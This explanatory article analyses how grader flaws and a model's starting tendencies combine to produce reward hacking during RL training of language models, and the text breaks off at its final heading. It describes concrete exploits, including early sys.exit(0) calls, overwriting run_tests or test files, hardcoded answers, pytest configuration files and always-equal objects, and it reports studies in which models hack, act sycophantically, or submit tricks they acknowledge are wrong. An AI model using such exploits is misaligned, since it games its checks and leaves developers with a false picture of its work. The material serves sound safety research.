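# How Grader Flaws and a Model's Prior Tendencies Combine to Produce Reward Hacking

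## Graders, exploits and what a model brings to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a language model attempts a task, and a program or a second model gives the attempt a score called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the first model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. AI developers rely on RL for programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answers without a human reading them.

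Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the intended task. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) attributes it to rewards that specify only part of what their designers want, so that training reinforces whatever satisfies that part, whether or not it is a real solution. Reward hacking requires both a scoring rule with a gap and a model that exploits it.

### One step of training

Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function, `second_largest`, that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. The prompt also shows the test file, `test.py`:

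```
from solution import second_largest
assert second_largest([3, 1, 2]) == 2
assert second_largest([5, 9, 7, 9]) == 7
```

The model under training writes its answer to `solution.py` in the same folder. Researchers call this model the policy, meaning the model as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt, and call each response sampled during training a rollout. The grader is whatever turns a rollout into a reward. Here it is a short script that runs `test.py` and reads the exit code, the number a program returns to the process that launched it when it finishes. Zero means success and any other code means failure, by the convention that Beazley (2017) describes for Python. A failed `assert` ends the program with a non-zero code, so the script gives a reward of 1 when the exit code is zero and 0 otherwise.

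Suppose the policy produces eight rollouts. Six sort the list and take the second-to-last element, which gives 9 for the second test list because 9 occurs twice. They earn 0. Another correctly removes the duplicates before sorting and earns 1. In the last rollout, the only working line inside the function is `sys.exit(0)`. When the first `assert` calls the function, the program immediately stops with exit code zero, and the grader awards 1 even though the function never processed a list.

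Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, judges each rollout against the others for the same prompt. If r_i is the reward of rollout i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

with the mean and the standard deviation taken over the group. In the example the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the two passing rollouts get an advantage of about +1.73 each and the six failures about −0.58 each. Nothing but rewards enters the formula. The correct solution and the early exit therefore receive exactly the same push.

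For each rollout, the algorithm computes the ratio of its probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it. The update raises this ratio when the rollout's advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. Clipping removes the gain from pushing the ratio outside a narrow band around 1, which keeps each step small. Another term penalises drift from a reference policy, often the model before the run. When the grader scores only the finished answer, every token (word fragment) in a rollout gets the same advantage, so if that advantage is positive, the `sys.exit(0)` line and any harmless comment beside it both become more likely.

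Real runs do this on a larger scale. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained its reasoning model, describes sampling 16 outputs for each of 32 questions, or 512 per step, and grading code by running it against predefined test cases. DeepSeek also replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep pulling the model back to where it began.

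If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) describes the result as stagnation, in which the learning signal vanishes because the sampled answers are alike. An early exit is strongly reinforced if the other seven rollouts fail, but not if they are all correct solutions. If no rollout contains the early exit, this step cannot reward it.

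### Three ways to pass without solving the problem

An exploit is a behaviour that earns reward through a gap in the grading. Gui lists three familiar ones for software tasks: changing or deleting the tests, special-casing the test inputs, and exiting early with a success status. All three work on `second_largest`, but each requires rather different knowledge.

To replace the tests, the policy overwrites `test.py` with a file that contains no `assert`. This requires knowing or guessing that the grader will run the copy in the folder and not a clean one from elsewhere, but it doesn't require knowing how to find a second-largest number. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a testbed built around this kind of access. The models receive an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the checking function in another, and can edit both. A model can rewrite the checking function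 so that it always returns True, or leave it alone and change the puzzle's target number to something easier.

Hardcoding requires no knowledge of the test machinery. The policy only has to see the expected answers, and here the prompt prints them. The function body can then be a single line:

```
return 2 if xs == [3, 1, 2] else 7
```

This passes both tests and is wrong for nearly every other list. The same idea takes more skill in larger programs, and can require more programming than many honest fixes. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined patches to real software projects and found one that recognised the test's random seeds from the state of the random-number generator and returned answers from a prepared table.

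To use the early exit, the policy must have learned that exit code zero means success and that its own code runs in the same process as the tests, so that stopping one stops the other. The *Exit codes* page in the manual for pytest, the most common Python testing tool, defines code 0 as the result when all tests were collected and passed. Any model trained on a lot of text about Python has probably encountered this convention many times, in contexts unrelated to cheating. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, did not rely on this exposure and instead described early exits and hardcoding in the prompt, with a short worked example of each.

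A model that knows an exploit may still not use it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave various models reference material for new problems, consisting of ten passing submissions from an agent that had learned to hack. The agent usually hacked by adding a configuration file that pytest loads automatically and that turns failures into passes in the test report. Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in about 85% of its submissions, and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Hu and colleagues conclude that a model adopts a hack only if it is both able to implement it and willing to use it. A low rate can come from a lack of either, but GPT-5.5 is a strong coder, so a lack of ability is the less likely explanation.

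### Flaw, exploit and hack

People often use "flaw", "exploit" and "reward hacking" interchangeably, which makes it very hard to work out what is to blame. A flaw is a gap between what the grader rewards and what its designers wanted. It belongs to the environment, meaning the prompts, files, permissions and grader that the policy works with. An exploit is a behaviour that takes advantage of a flaw. A policy reward hacks when it earns reward through exploits and leaves the intended task undone.

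The `second_largest` environment has at least three flaws. The policy can write to the test file, the prompt shows every test, and the grader decides pass or fail from an exit code that the solution can set. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) would sort these into flawed reward signals and insufficiently constrained environments, though it acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. Here, "flaw" covers both, since either one lets a wrong answer earn reward.

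Each flaw can be fixed without fixing the others. If the grader restores the original `test.py` before running it, overwriting the file gains nothing, but `sys.exit(0)` still works. The same line of code can therefore be an exploit against one grader and a failed answer against another. The research group EleutherAI built its testbed, djinn, with graders that differ in this way. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes 26 kinds of exploit in djinn, each with a grader that it can beat, plus one grader meant to be secure.

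A grader that blocks one exploit can still allow another. For auditing, Hu and colleagues wrote a strict grader that runs the solution in a separate process, calls the function directly and compares the returned value with the expected one. A solution that exits early returns no value, so it fails. Some of their models still passed by hardcoding answers, because the strict grader used the same test inputs as the leaky one.

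Because grader flaws are in software, an engineer can look for them before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tests graders by fuzzing, which means feeding them large numbers of deliberately bad answers. A toy code grader with planted bugs accepted about 56% of the wrong programs. In a step-by-step repair, the rate fell from 55% to 26% once the grader stopped counting printed text as a correct result, and to zero once it also ran hidden tests. The experiment shows that a grader's flaws can exist and be measured without a policy, but the percentages are weak evidence about production graders, because Ray planted the bugs and chose the wrong answers to exploit them.

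Flaws are harder to measure when nobody planted them. Rajan had language models attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and counted a task as hackable if its tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. With the same tests, the hackable share was 22.4% when Claude Sonnet 4 was the attacker and 57.8% when the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 was. The flaws were in the environment, but how many were found depended on the attacker, which is a problem for a developer who wants to certify a grader against a model that does not exist yet.

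Deciding whether a given rollout is a hack requires evidence beyond a flaw in the grader. *BenchShield* (2026), a study of the software that runs agent evaluations, argues that an inspector can find the conditions that enable a hack in advance, but that only records from the run can show whether an attempt affected the score. Khalifa and colleagues can compute the right answer exactly in their puzzle environment, so they count a rollout as a hack if it passes the visible check and fails the true one. Hu and colleagues count a rollout as a hack only if a detector finds a known exploit in the code, the leaky grader passes the submission, and the strict grader fails it. Without the last condition, a program that solved the problem but also contained a needless `sys.exit(0)` would count as a hack. Their rule misses any exploit that isn't on the list of known ones, including hardcoding.

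### What "prior" refers to

In any one RL run, a model's prior is the set of probabilities that the starting model, the policy at the run's first step, gives to different behaviours. Discussions of reward hacking often refer to a "pretrained prior", meaning tendencies learned from internet text, but later stages of training can also shape these probabilities. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, is usually followed by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and then possibly by several rounds of RL.

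DeepSeek's models show how much the starting model for RL can differ. The developers trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a pretrained base model, so "pretrained prior" is accurate there. DeepSeek-R1 had a second RL stage, which followed fine-tuning on conversational examples, a first RL stage, and another round of fine-tuning that drew partly on selected model outputs. Calling the tendencies it brought to that second stage "pretrained" would leave out most of the training that could have shaped them.

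Fine-tuning data can include hacks by accident. Khalifa and colleagues collected example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept those that passed the tests, a common way of filtering such data. About 1.2% of the examples they kept were hacks. Rajan found a similar problem in published data that other researchers had used to fine-tune a coding agent, where an AI reviewer judged 6.9% of 873 passing solutions to be wrong fixes. No human checked those labels, and two further AI reviews put the range at 6.4% to 10.5%. Other teams teach models about hacks on purpose. One team built *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, a version of the open model Qwen3-8B, for research on hacking. They first trained it on material about hacks, then fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations to restore its coding and chat ability, and measured its behaviour before any RL.

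A prior also depends on the prompt, because a policy is a distribution over responses to a prompt. A system prompt that describes `sys.exit(0)` can make the exploit more likely without changing the model's weights. The baseline rate is the share of the starting model's rollouts that contain a given exploit, so it can be interpreted only alongside the prompts that produced those rollouts. During training, discovery is the first time a sampled exploit earns more reward than the other rollouts in its comparison group, as the early exit did against the six failures above. Onset is the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks.

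A model may look for exploits even when the environment has none. Gui gave current coding models 20 hard tasks in a sandbox with no network connection and with every later version of the code removed, so there was no leaked answer to find. Nearly every model looked for one anyway, and some searched deep in the version-control system's internal storage. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in earlier RL environments that did leak answers. The study did not train any models to test that explanation, but if it is right, the tendencies a model brings to one training run come partly from flaws in the environments of earlier runs.

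Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a blog post from a company that trains models with RL, contrasts two views of reward hacking. The traditional view is that hacking is a specification problem: the reward is too vague or too fragile, and models inevitably find the holes. Prime Intellect considers this partly true but of little practical help beyond the advice to write better rewards, so it proposes studying hacking as a matter of training dynamics as well. In the example above, the early exit earned its reward because the grader relied on an exit code and because one rollout in eight happened to try it. Since the hacking required both, it is hard to say which one caused it.

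## Why an exploit must be tried before it can be rewarded

A training step cannot reward an early exit that appears in none of its rollouts. The same holds for every other exploit, and it leads to a general argument about when a flaw in a grader starts to matter:

1. The training algorithm computes each update from the rollouts it has just sampled and the rewards they earned.
2. A response that the policy did not sample has no reward, and therefore no advantage.
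3. So a flaw cannot directly push the policy towards an exploit until a rollout contains that exploit.

Suppose two training runs have the same starting model, prompts and random seed, but one has a flawed grader and the other a perfect one. As long as the graders agree on every rollout, the runs make the same updates and the two models stay identical. They diverge at the first rollout that the graders score differently. If a test suite wrongly accepts `sys.exit(0)`, that flaw could go thousands of steps without affecting training, until a rollout uses the exploit.

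The prompts have to be the same in both runs because a prompt can influence the policy before any reward is given, for example by including the expected answers. The argument also assumes on-policy training, in which the policy learns only from its own recent rollouts. If developers mix in responses from another model, an update can reinforce an exploit that the policy has never produced.

### The exact version

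A toy policy makes the second premise exact. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, train a policy that is only a table, with 16 possible responses to each of 512 prompts. Each response has an adjustable number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. After sampling G responses to a prompt, their version of GRPO changes the logit of response c by

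(η / G) × Σ A_i × (1[a_i = c] − π(c))

Here η is the learning rate, A_i is the advantage of sample i, and π(c) is the current probability of c. The term 1[a_i = c] is 1 if sample i was c and 0 otherwise. When c is not among the samples, that term is always 0, and the sum reduces to −π(c) × Σ A_i. Advantages are deviations from the group's mean, so they add up to zero, and the logit of an unsampled response doesn't move. Its probability can still shift a little, because the probabilities of all 16 responses must add up to one.

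A language model produces every response from the same weights instead of from such a table, so reinforcing one response changes the probabilities of others. Soubki and colleagues deal with this by deriving the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to track a trait's average across the generations of an evolving population. The equation holds regardless of how the update came about.

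Let s be 1 for a response that contains the exploit and 0 for any other. The average of s over the policy's responses is then p, the probability of the exploit. Let ω be a response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The exploit's new probability is the average of ω × s under the old policy, which gives

Δp = E[ωs] − p

This is the covariance between ω and s, because the average of ω is 1. The full Price equation has a second term for traits whose score can change while the response stays the same. A given program either contains the exploit or doesn't, so that term is zero here. Only responses with the exploit contribute to E[ωs]. If ω̄ is the average reweighting of those responses, then E[ωs] = p × ω̄, and

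Δp = p × (ω̄ − 1)

Suppose that p, the probability of an exploit response, is 0.001 and that an update makes exploit responses 1.5 times as likely on average. Then p rises by 0.0005. If p is zero, it stays at zero, however much reward the exploit would have earned. The derivation assumes that an update can't make a response possible if it had zero probability before.

Soubki and colleagues point out that calculating ω requires the updated policy, so the equation can account for a change but cannot predict one. The equation also shows a gap in the simple argument. An exploit missing from one step's rollouts usually still has a probability above zero, and the equation does not require ω̄ to be exactly 1. Rewards for other responses could therefore make the exploit more likely before it has been sampled.

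### A worked case: overwriting the tests

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studies an exploit that is very rare at the start of training. The experiments use Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, and medium and hard problems from the programming-practice site Leetcode. Each prompt mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution. If the model's answer defines its own function with that name, the new definition replaces the real one, and the grader runs whatever tests the model wrote. The prompt doesn't explain this. Passing the tests earns a reward of 3.0, whether the tests are real or the model's own, and code that compiles earns another 0.5.

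The researchers also run every answer against the true tests, so they can sort the answers without a human or AI judge. An answer is a hack if it overwrites `run_tests`, passes its own version and fails the true tests. If it fails its own version as well, it is an attempted hack. Answers that overwrite the function but contain a correct solution form a separate category. Some of the replacement functions contain only `pass`, some print results without checking them, and others test only the easy examples from the problem statement.

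Before training, 0.09% of the model's responses were hacks or attempted hacks. The first experiments used three runs of 200 steps for each setup. With the loophole in place, the model learned to hack in every run after about 80 to 100 steps. On test problems, the trained models hacked about 79% of the time, and in another 14% of responses they solved the problem but overwrote the tests anyway. Models trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time. In a later, larger version of the study, with ten runs of 400 steps, the model hacked in every run on the standard problems unless the researchers intervened.

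The starting model was the same with and without the loophole, so the difference in hacking comes from the environment. But the version without the loophole also leaves out the sentence about `run_tests()`, so the comparison changes two things. A small model might define the function because it misreads that sentence as a request. The team checked for this with a prompt explaining that the function uses assertions and raises an error if any test fails. The model still learned to hack, but the rate was only about 21%. That was a single run, so the drop may be chance, but misunderstanding could also account for some of the original 79%.

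### How long the first attempt takes

If each rollout independently contains the exploit with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n rollouts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Wong and colleagues sample 16 responses to each of 16 prompts, or 256 rollouts per step. If each rollout has probability p = 0.0009 of containing an exploit, the expected number of exploits per step is 0.23, and the chance of at least one is 21%. The first exploit appears after about five steps on average, and the chance of seeing one within 20 steps is 99%.

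A much rarer exploit can easily go untried for the whole run. If p is one in a million, 200 steps produce 51,200 rollouts and only about a 5% chance of at least one attempt. The run would need about 2,700 steps for a 50% chance. A developer who saw no hacking in 200 steps could not conclude that the grader was sound.

The calculation assumes that the rollouts are independent and that p is the same for every prompt and at every step, but neither assumption is quite true. The model probably tries the exploit more often on some problems than on others, and when attempts cluster on a few prompts, a step is less likely to contain any. Suppose all attempts come from 1% of the prompts, where the model tries the exploit in 9% of rollouts. The overall rate is still 0.09%, but the chance of at least one attempt in a step falls from 21% to about 12%. The policy also changes after every update, so the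 baseline rate describes only the first step.

The baseline rate of 0.09% is uncertain. In the first round, the team sampled ten answers to each of the 113 test problems, for a total of 1,130 responses. If the 0.09% comes from that set, it represents a single response, and the true rate could be several times higher or many times lower.

A wait of about five steps for the first attempt is compatible with hacking that takes 80 to 100 steps to appear, because the two figures measure different events. Wong and colleagues count a run as having hacked once hacks outnumber correct answers in a training step. The exploit has already spread by then, so the first successful hack must come earlier. It may still come well after the first attempt, because the 0.09% includes attempts that earned nothing extra. If only one in ten of those responses was a successful hack, the average wait for the first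 success would be about 44 steps. The rest of the delay is the time the exploit takes to spread from one rollout until hacks outnumber correct answers.

### Why one success may not be enough

As with the early exit, an exploit that the grader accepts gets no push if every other rollout in its group passes too. Between that case and a lone success, the push varies widely. With pass-or-fail rewards, if k of the n rollouts pass, the mean reward is k/n and the standard deviation is √(k(n − k))/n. The advantage of each passing rollout simplifies to

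A = √((n − k) / k)

In a group of 16, a successful exploit gets the following advantage:

| Other rollouts that pass | Advantage of the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.87 |
| 3 | 1.73 |
| 8 | 0.88 |
| 14 | 0.26 |
| 15 | 0 |

These figures use a standard deviation with n in the denominator. Some implementations use n − 1, which changes 3.87 to 3.75, and Soubki and colleagues use both conventions in different experiments. The extra 0.5 for code that compiles makes no difference if all 16 programs compile, because subtracting the mean removes it.

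So training strongly reinforces an exploit on a problem the model cannot solve, but does not reinforce the same exploit on a problem it always solves. If so, hard problems should encourage hacking, and Wong and colleagues tested this by changing the mix of problems. The model initially solved about 20% of their standard set, and all ten runs on that set hacked. On an easier set, where the model initially solved 49% of problems, only 60% of runs hacked, and those runs started about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the easier-set runs to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the remaining runs were not just slow to hack.

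The result fits the advantage formula, but the method of counting hacked runs exaggerates it somewhat. An overwritten test counts as a hack only if the solution fails the true tests, and a run counts as hacked only if hacks outnumber correct answers. Both conditions are harder to meet on easy problems, even if the model overwrites the tests just as often.

Another experiment separates the first hack from the later spread of hacking. The researchers rewarded the fraction of tests passed instead of using all-or-nothing rewards. Partly correct solutions then raise the group's mean reward, which reduces a hack's advantage. The first hack came no later than under all-or-nothing rewards, but the first 50 hacks had a lower average advantage, and hacking took longer to spread. The overall delay was small and not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence, though in the direction the formula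 predicts.

Training can reinforce an exploit even when honest work earns a higher reward. The project's earlier paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), introduced a medical chat environment that partly rewards sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user regardless of the facts. In the later version, a response that matches a real doctor's advice earns 1.0, and one that wrongly agrees with the patient's suggested diagnosis earns 0.5. If one sycophantic response in a group of 16 earns 0.5 and the rest earn nothing, its advantage is 3.87, the same as if it had earned 1.0, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. If another response in the group is correct, the sycophantic response still has an advantage of about 1.54.

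Qwen3-4B was sometimes sycophantic before training, so training could reward this exploit almost immediately. Wong and colleagues describe the model as learning to hack progressively in this environment, so they report rates of hacking rather than the number of runs that hacked. In a third environment, the model writes short biographies and the reward gives detail double weight. Language models add plausible details without any encouragement, and hacking appeared much earlier in training there than in the coding environment. The tasks and rewards differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the order matches what the waiting-time calculation predicts.

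### Almost nothing has a probability of zero

By the Price equation, an exploit is certain to stay out of reach only if its probability is exactly zero. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability each time it chooses a token, so the probability of a whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities, is never exactly zero. In principle, then, the model could produce any exploit that fits within the length limit from the first step of training, and a low baseline rate only delays its discovery. In practice, if the delay is a million steps, the exploit will effectively never be found.

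The software that generates the rollouts can turn a small probability into zero. Wong and colleagues use two common sampling settings, a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. Top-p sampling then keeps tokens, from most to least likely, until their probabilities add up to at least 0.95, and discards the rest.

Suppose that after finishing its solution, the model assigns a 90% probability to ending the answer and 10% to starting another function. At a temperature of 0.7, these become about 96% and 4%. The first option exceeds the 95% cutoff by itself, so the sampler discards the second, and the model never starts another function at that point.

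This zero need not be permanent, because the sampler will start to include the second option if later updates raise it from 10% to 15%. That breaks the assumption behind the Price equation, since a response with no chance of appearing before the update has some chance after it. Soubki and colleagues avoid the problem in their language-model experiments by sampling at a temperature of 1 without discarding any tokens. Because sampling settings can rule out a response entirely, a baseline rate that a developer measures with one set of settings may be badly wrong for another.

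### Exploits that grow without being rewarded

The gap in the simple argument was that an exploit could become more likely before it earns any reward. Wong and colleagues saw something similar when they tried to prevent hacking by screening. They used the true tests to identify every hack and removed it from the update, so that it had no advantage and did not count towards the group's average. Although no hack could earn reward, hacking still rose to 0.9% in the first round of experiments, compared with about 0% when the researchers penalised hacks. In the longer version, hacking broke out in four of the ten runs.

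Their explanation is that screening removed hacks but left in closely related behaviour. A response that solves the problem and also overwrites `run_tests` does not count as a hack, and it earns the full reward. That reward also reinforces the tokens that overwrite the tests, so the model becomes more likely to overwrite them in general. When it does this on a problem it cannot solve, the result is a hack.

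A perfect grader would not have the same effect as screening. Suppose that 4 of the 16 responses in a group overwrite the tests, and that 1 of those 4 and 3 of the other 12 are correct, so overwriting is unrelated to correctness. A perfect grader passes the 4 correct responses. The correct overwriter gets an advantage of +1.73 and the 3 incorrect ones get −0.58 each, which adds up to zero. Screening removes those 3 as hacks and leaves 13 responses, of which 4 pass. The correct overwriter now gets +1.5, and overwriting is reinforced on net because the researchers deleted the incorrect responses that overwrote the tests.

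Hacks can spread without ever earning a reward, but in the screening runs the policy still sampled the exploit before it spread. The researchers could only remove hacks that the policy had already produced, and overwriting the tests did earn reward when it came with a correct solution.

Soubki and colleagues provide a cleaner example of one behaviour strengthening another. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on arithmetic questions with four answer options. Except in a control condition, each prompt included a suggestion from the user, such as "My guess is B." The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates.

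The researchers gave the model 512 questions, each with two different wrong suggestions, and checked whether its answer changed with the suggestion. The model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in one of three runs where training suggestions were right 50% of the time, and in two of three runs at both 75% and 90%. When training suggestions were right only 10% or 25% of the time, changing the suggestion had almost no effect by the end of training. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess, so the model had nothing to gain from copying it.

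Following a wrong suggestion never earned a reward in these runs. The behavior spread because copying correct suggestions was rewarded, and the model learned to copy in general. The Price equation accounted for the change closely. In each condition, its average estimate ended within 0.016 of the measured value, on a scale where 1 means the model always copies the suggestion. Results varied between runs with equally accurate suggestions, so the reward alone did not determine whether the model learned to copy or to calculate.

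The experiment shows that ω̄ can be above 1 for a kind of response that has never earned a reward. It doesn't show that ordinary rewards can make a one-in-a-million exploit likely enough for a model to try, because copying is an easy behaviour that a model is likely to try early, and the training prompts rewarded it often.

### What a flawed reward teaches before hacking is common

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for changes in the model that come before frequent hacking. Their main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on competitive programming problems, and the reward was the fraction of tests passed in an incomplete test suite. A solution could exploit this suite by exiting early, adding a pytest configuration file, or returning an object that compares as equal to any expected answer. A complete test suite, not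 used in training, measured whether the solution worked. A solution counted as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the tests in the incomplete suite and less than 10% of those in the complete one.

At regular points in training, the researchers showed the model a fixed collection of solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the grader would accept it, and, if it was wrong but would pass, what would make it pass. Two other language models scored the answers. By these measures, the model became able to judge correctness at about step 27, predict the grader's verdict at about step 47, and explain an exploit at about step 103. Sustained hacking began at about step 164.

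The timing is consistent with the claim that learning starts with a sampled exploit, even though the model could explain exploits long before its hacking became sustained. Beigi and colleagues define sustained hacking as a hack rate of at least 25% in two evaluations in a row, so individual hacks can occur earlier. In one of their examples, the model uses the always-equal object at step 40, more than 60 steps before it could reliably explain an exploit. In a comment at that point, the model treats the trick as a valid way to match the target. By step 140, it acknowledges that the same trick does not solve the problem and submits it anyway. The ability to explain exploits may therefore be partly a result of early rewarded hacks. The ability to judge correctness, which came first, is useful under any grader.

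The measurements still help predict how a model moves from its first hack to frequent hacking. Beigi and colleagues compared checkpoints, saved copies of the model from different points in training. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, those that did best on all three questions reached an average hack rate of 37% within 20 steps. Checkpoints that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but did badly on the questions reached only 25%. The current hack rate alone therefore doesn't fully predict how likely a model is to hack soon.

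The researchers also tested whether these abilities contribute to hacking or merely accompany it, by removing directions in the model's internal activations that corresponded to the three abilities. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding problems fell only from 61% to 59%. The intervention affected more than cheating. It also made solutions that passed the flawed tests and partly worked less common, and ordinary failures more common.

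In another experiment, Beigi and colleagues took the model at about step 180, when it hacked 40% of the time, and switched to rewards from the complete test suite. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the model still did almost as well on the three questions. When they restored the flawed reward after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. They link the quick return to the abilities the model had kept.

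The waiting-time calculation offers a simpler explanation for at least some of it. The two runs had the same flaw but different models. At a hack rate of 3%, a group of 16 rollouts has a 39% chance of containing a hack, so the second run had practically no discovery phase.

### The claim that survives

A flaw in the grader cannot influence on-policy training until the policy produces a rollout that the algorithm treats differently because of the flaw. But a language model can become more likely to use an exploit it has never tried, because updates that reward other behaviour can raise the exploit's probability, as the copied suggestions show. A hack can spread even when researchers remove every instance of it from the updates. Any change in the exploit's probability before the flaw affects training has a cause that would also operate with a perfect grader, such as the wording of the prompts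 or rewards for related behaviour.

An exploit with a non-zero probability appears after an unpredictable delay. More rollouts shorten the delay, as does anything that makes the exploit more likely, including training on tasks where the same behaviour is harmless. Once a successful exploit appears, training strongly reinforces it only if most of the other rollouts in its group have failed. Qwen3-4B rarely overwrote the tests, but it did so often enough for the exploit to appear within a few dozen steps, on problems that the model usually got wrong. If the starting rate had been one in a million, the model would probably not have used the loophole at any point in the run.

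## What makes a model likely to try an exploit

A model might almost never exit early because it hasn't learned what exit codes do, because it can't write a working exploit, or because it knows the trick but writes ordinary solutions anyway. These causes all produce the same low baseline rate, but training affects them differently. For example, a document describing the exploit can teach a model what exit codes do, but it won't make the model better at programming. The baseline rate largely determines how long a training run goes before its first exploit, although *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that a higher rate does not by itself mean an earlier onset.

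### Knowledge, ability and tendency

A model has knowledge of an exploit if its weights or prompt contain enough information to work out that the exploit exists. It has the ability to use the exploit if it can write a working version on request. Its tendency is the baseline rate at which it uses the exploit when nobody asks it to. Researchers can test knowledge with questions, ability by telling the model to beat a flawed grader, and tendency by giving it the ordinary task.

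Training can teach a model much more about reward hacks while barely making it more likely to use them. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained models on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts. The documents described hacks that used early exits, always-equal objects and pytest configuration files. Asked general questions about reward hacking, the trained models mentioned these hacks 25% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 7% for models that had not seen the documents. On coding problems with no hints in the prompt, the original models never hacked, and the trained models did so extremely rarely.

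Training documents with similar vocabulary can also raise or lower a model's tendency to reward hack, depending on what they say. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic wrote one set of documents about a fictional Claude that often reward hacks and another about a Claude that never does. Both sets used reward-hacking terms about equally often, and neither demonstrated a hack. On requests designed to tempt the model, their largest model hacked 4.7% of the time before this training, 9.1% after training on the first set and 3.5% after training on the second. Two of the other models did not fully follow this pattern, and the language model that judged the responses had to apply some vague criteria, such as whether a text was too pretentious.

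The same team also gave a smaller model coding problems along with the grading code. Comments in the grading code showed that a submission could overwrite the test function, so the model didn't have to find the flaw itself, but it still rarely tried to use it. It tried the overwrite in 0.02% of cases without the documents and in 0.09% after reading about a Claude that hacks. It succeeded in only 0.03%, so about two in three of those attempts failed.

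Ability matters most in small models. Beigi and colleagues repeated their experiment with the incomplete test suite on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. By the end of training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model hacked 8% of the time, the 7-billion model 48%, and the 14-billion model 65%. The smallest model could also rarely explain how a hack worked. These rates were measured after RL, so they reflect what each model learned as well as what it started with.

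The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B was the best in these comparisons at judging and explaining hacks, but it hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models of similar size. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training partly suppressed the behaviour, though they did not test this. The result does show that, even after RL, a model can understand exploits better than other models and still use them less.

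### Test edits, hardcoding and early exits

An early exit takes one line and relies on a common convention, so a model needs little skill or knowledge to use one. Models still differ in how readily they do. Hu and colleagues at Meta trained four models on synthetic documents about the same three exploits that Golechha and colleagues used, then put all four in the same RL environment. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B came to favour early exits. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B favoured the pytest configuration file, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B began using early exits later and used them less often.

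*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that an agent's choice of exploit depends partly on how complex the exploit is compared with an honest solution. Complexity can't be the whole explanation here, because the configuration file is longer and more intricate than `sys.exit(0)`, and any model able to write the file could also have used the simpler exploit.

An exploit's appearance may matter too. Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 85% of its submissions after seeing ten examples from an agent that mainly used the configuration file, but in only 19% when the examples came from an agent that mainly exited early. The Meta team's explanation is that the file looks like reusable test infrastructure, while a bare exit has no obvious connection to solving the problem. If so, a model has a separate tendency to use each exploit rather than one general willingness to cheat, and that tendency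 depends partly on how much the exploit resembles normal code.

Test edits closely resemble normal code because programmers often write tests next to their solutions. A model could overwrite `run_tests()` out of this habit, without intending to cheat. *Steering RL Training*, an early report on the Leetcode experiments with Qwen3-4B, shows that even a small model can do this in many ways. Some replacement functions check only a few hardcoded answers, some expect the wrong values the solution produces, and others call a homemade `assertEqual` that never raises an error. These examples come from trained models, so they show what Qwen3-4B could learn to write, not what it tended to write at the start. At that point, it overwrote the tests and failed the problem in only 0.09% of responses.

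Hardcoding is the hardest of the three to attribute to a tendency, because a model whose program handles only the examples in the prompt may have programmed badly without intending to cheat. Both Qwen models in the Meta experiments learned to hardcode test answers, although the synthetic documents concentrated on other exploits. The prompts included test cases, so the models had answers to copy.

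### Why Qwen 3 was slow to start hacking

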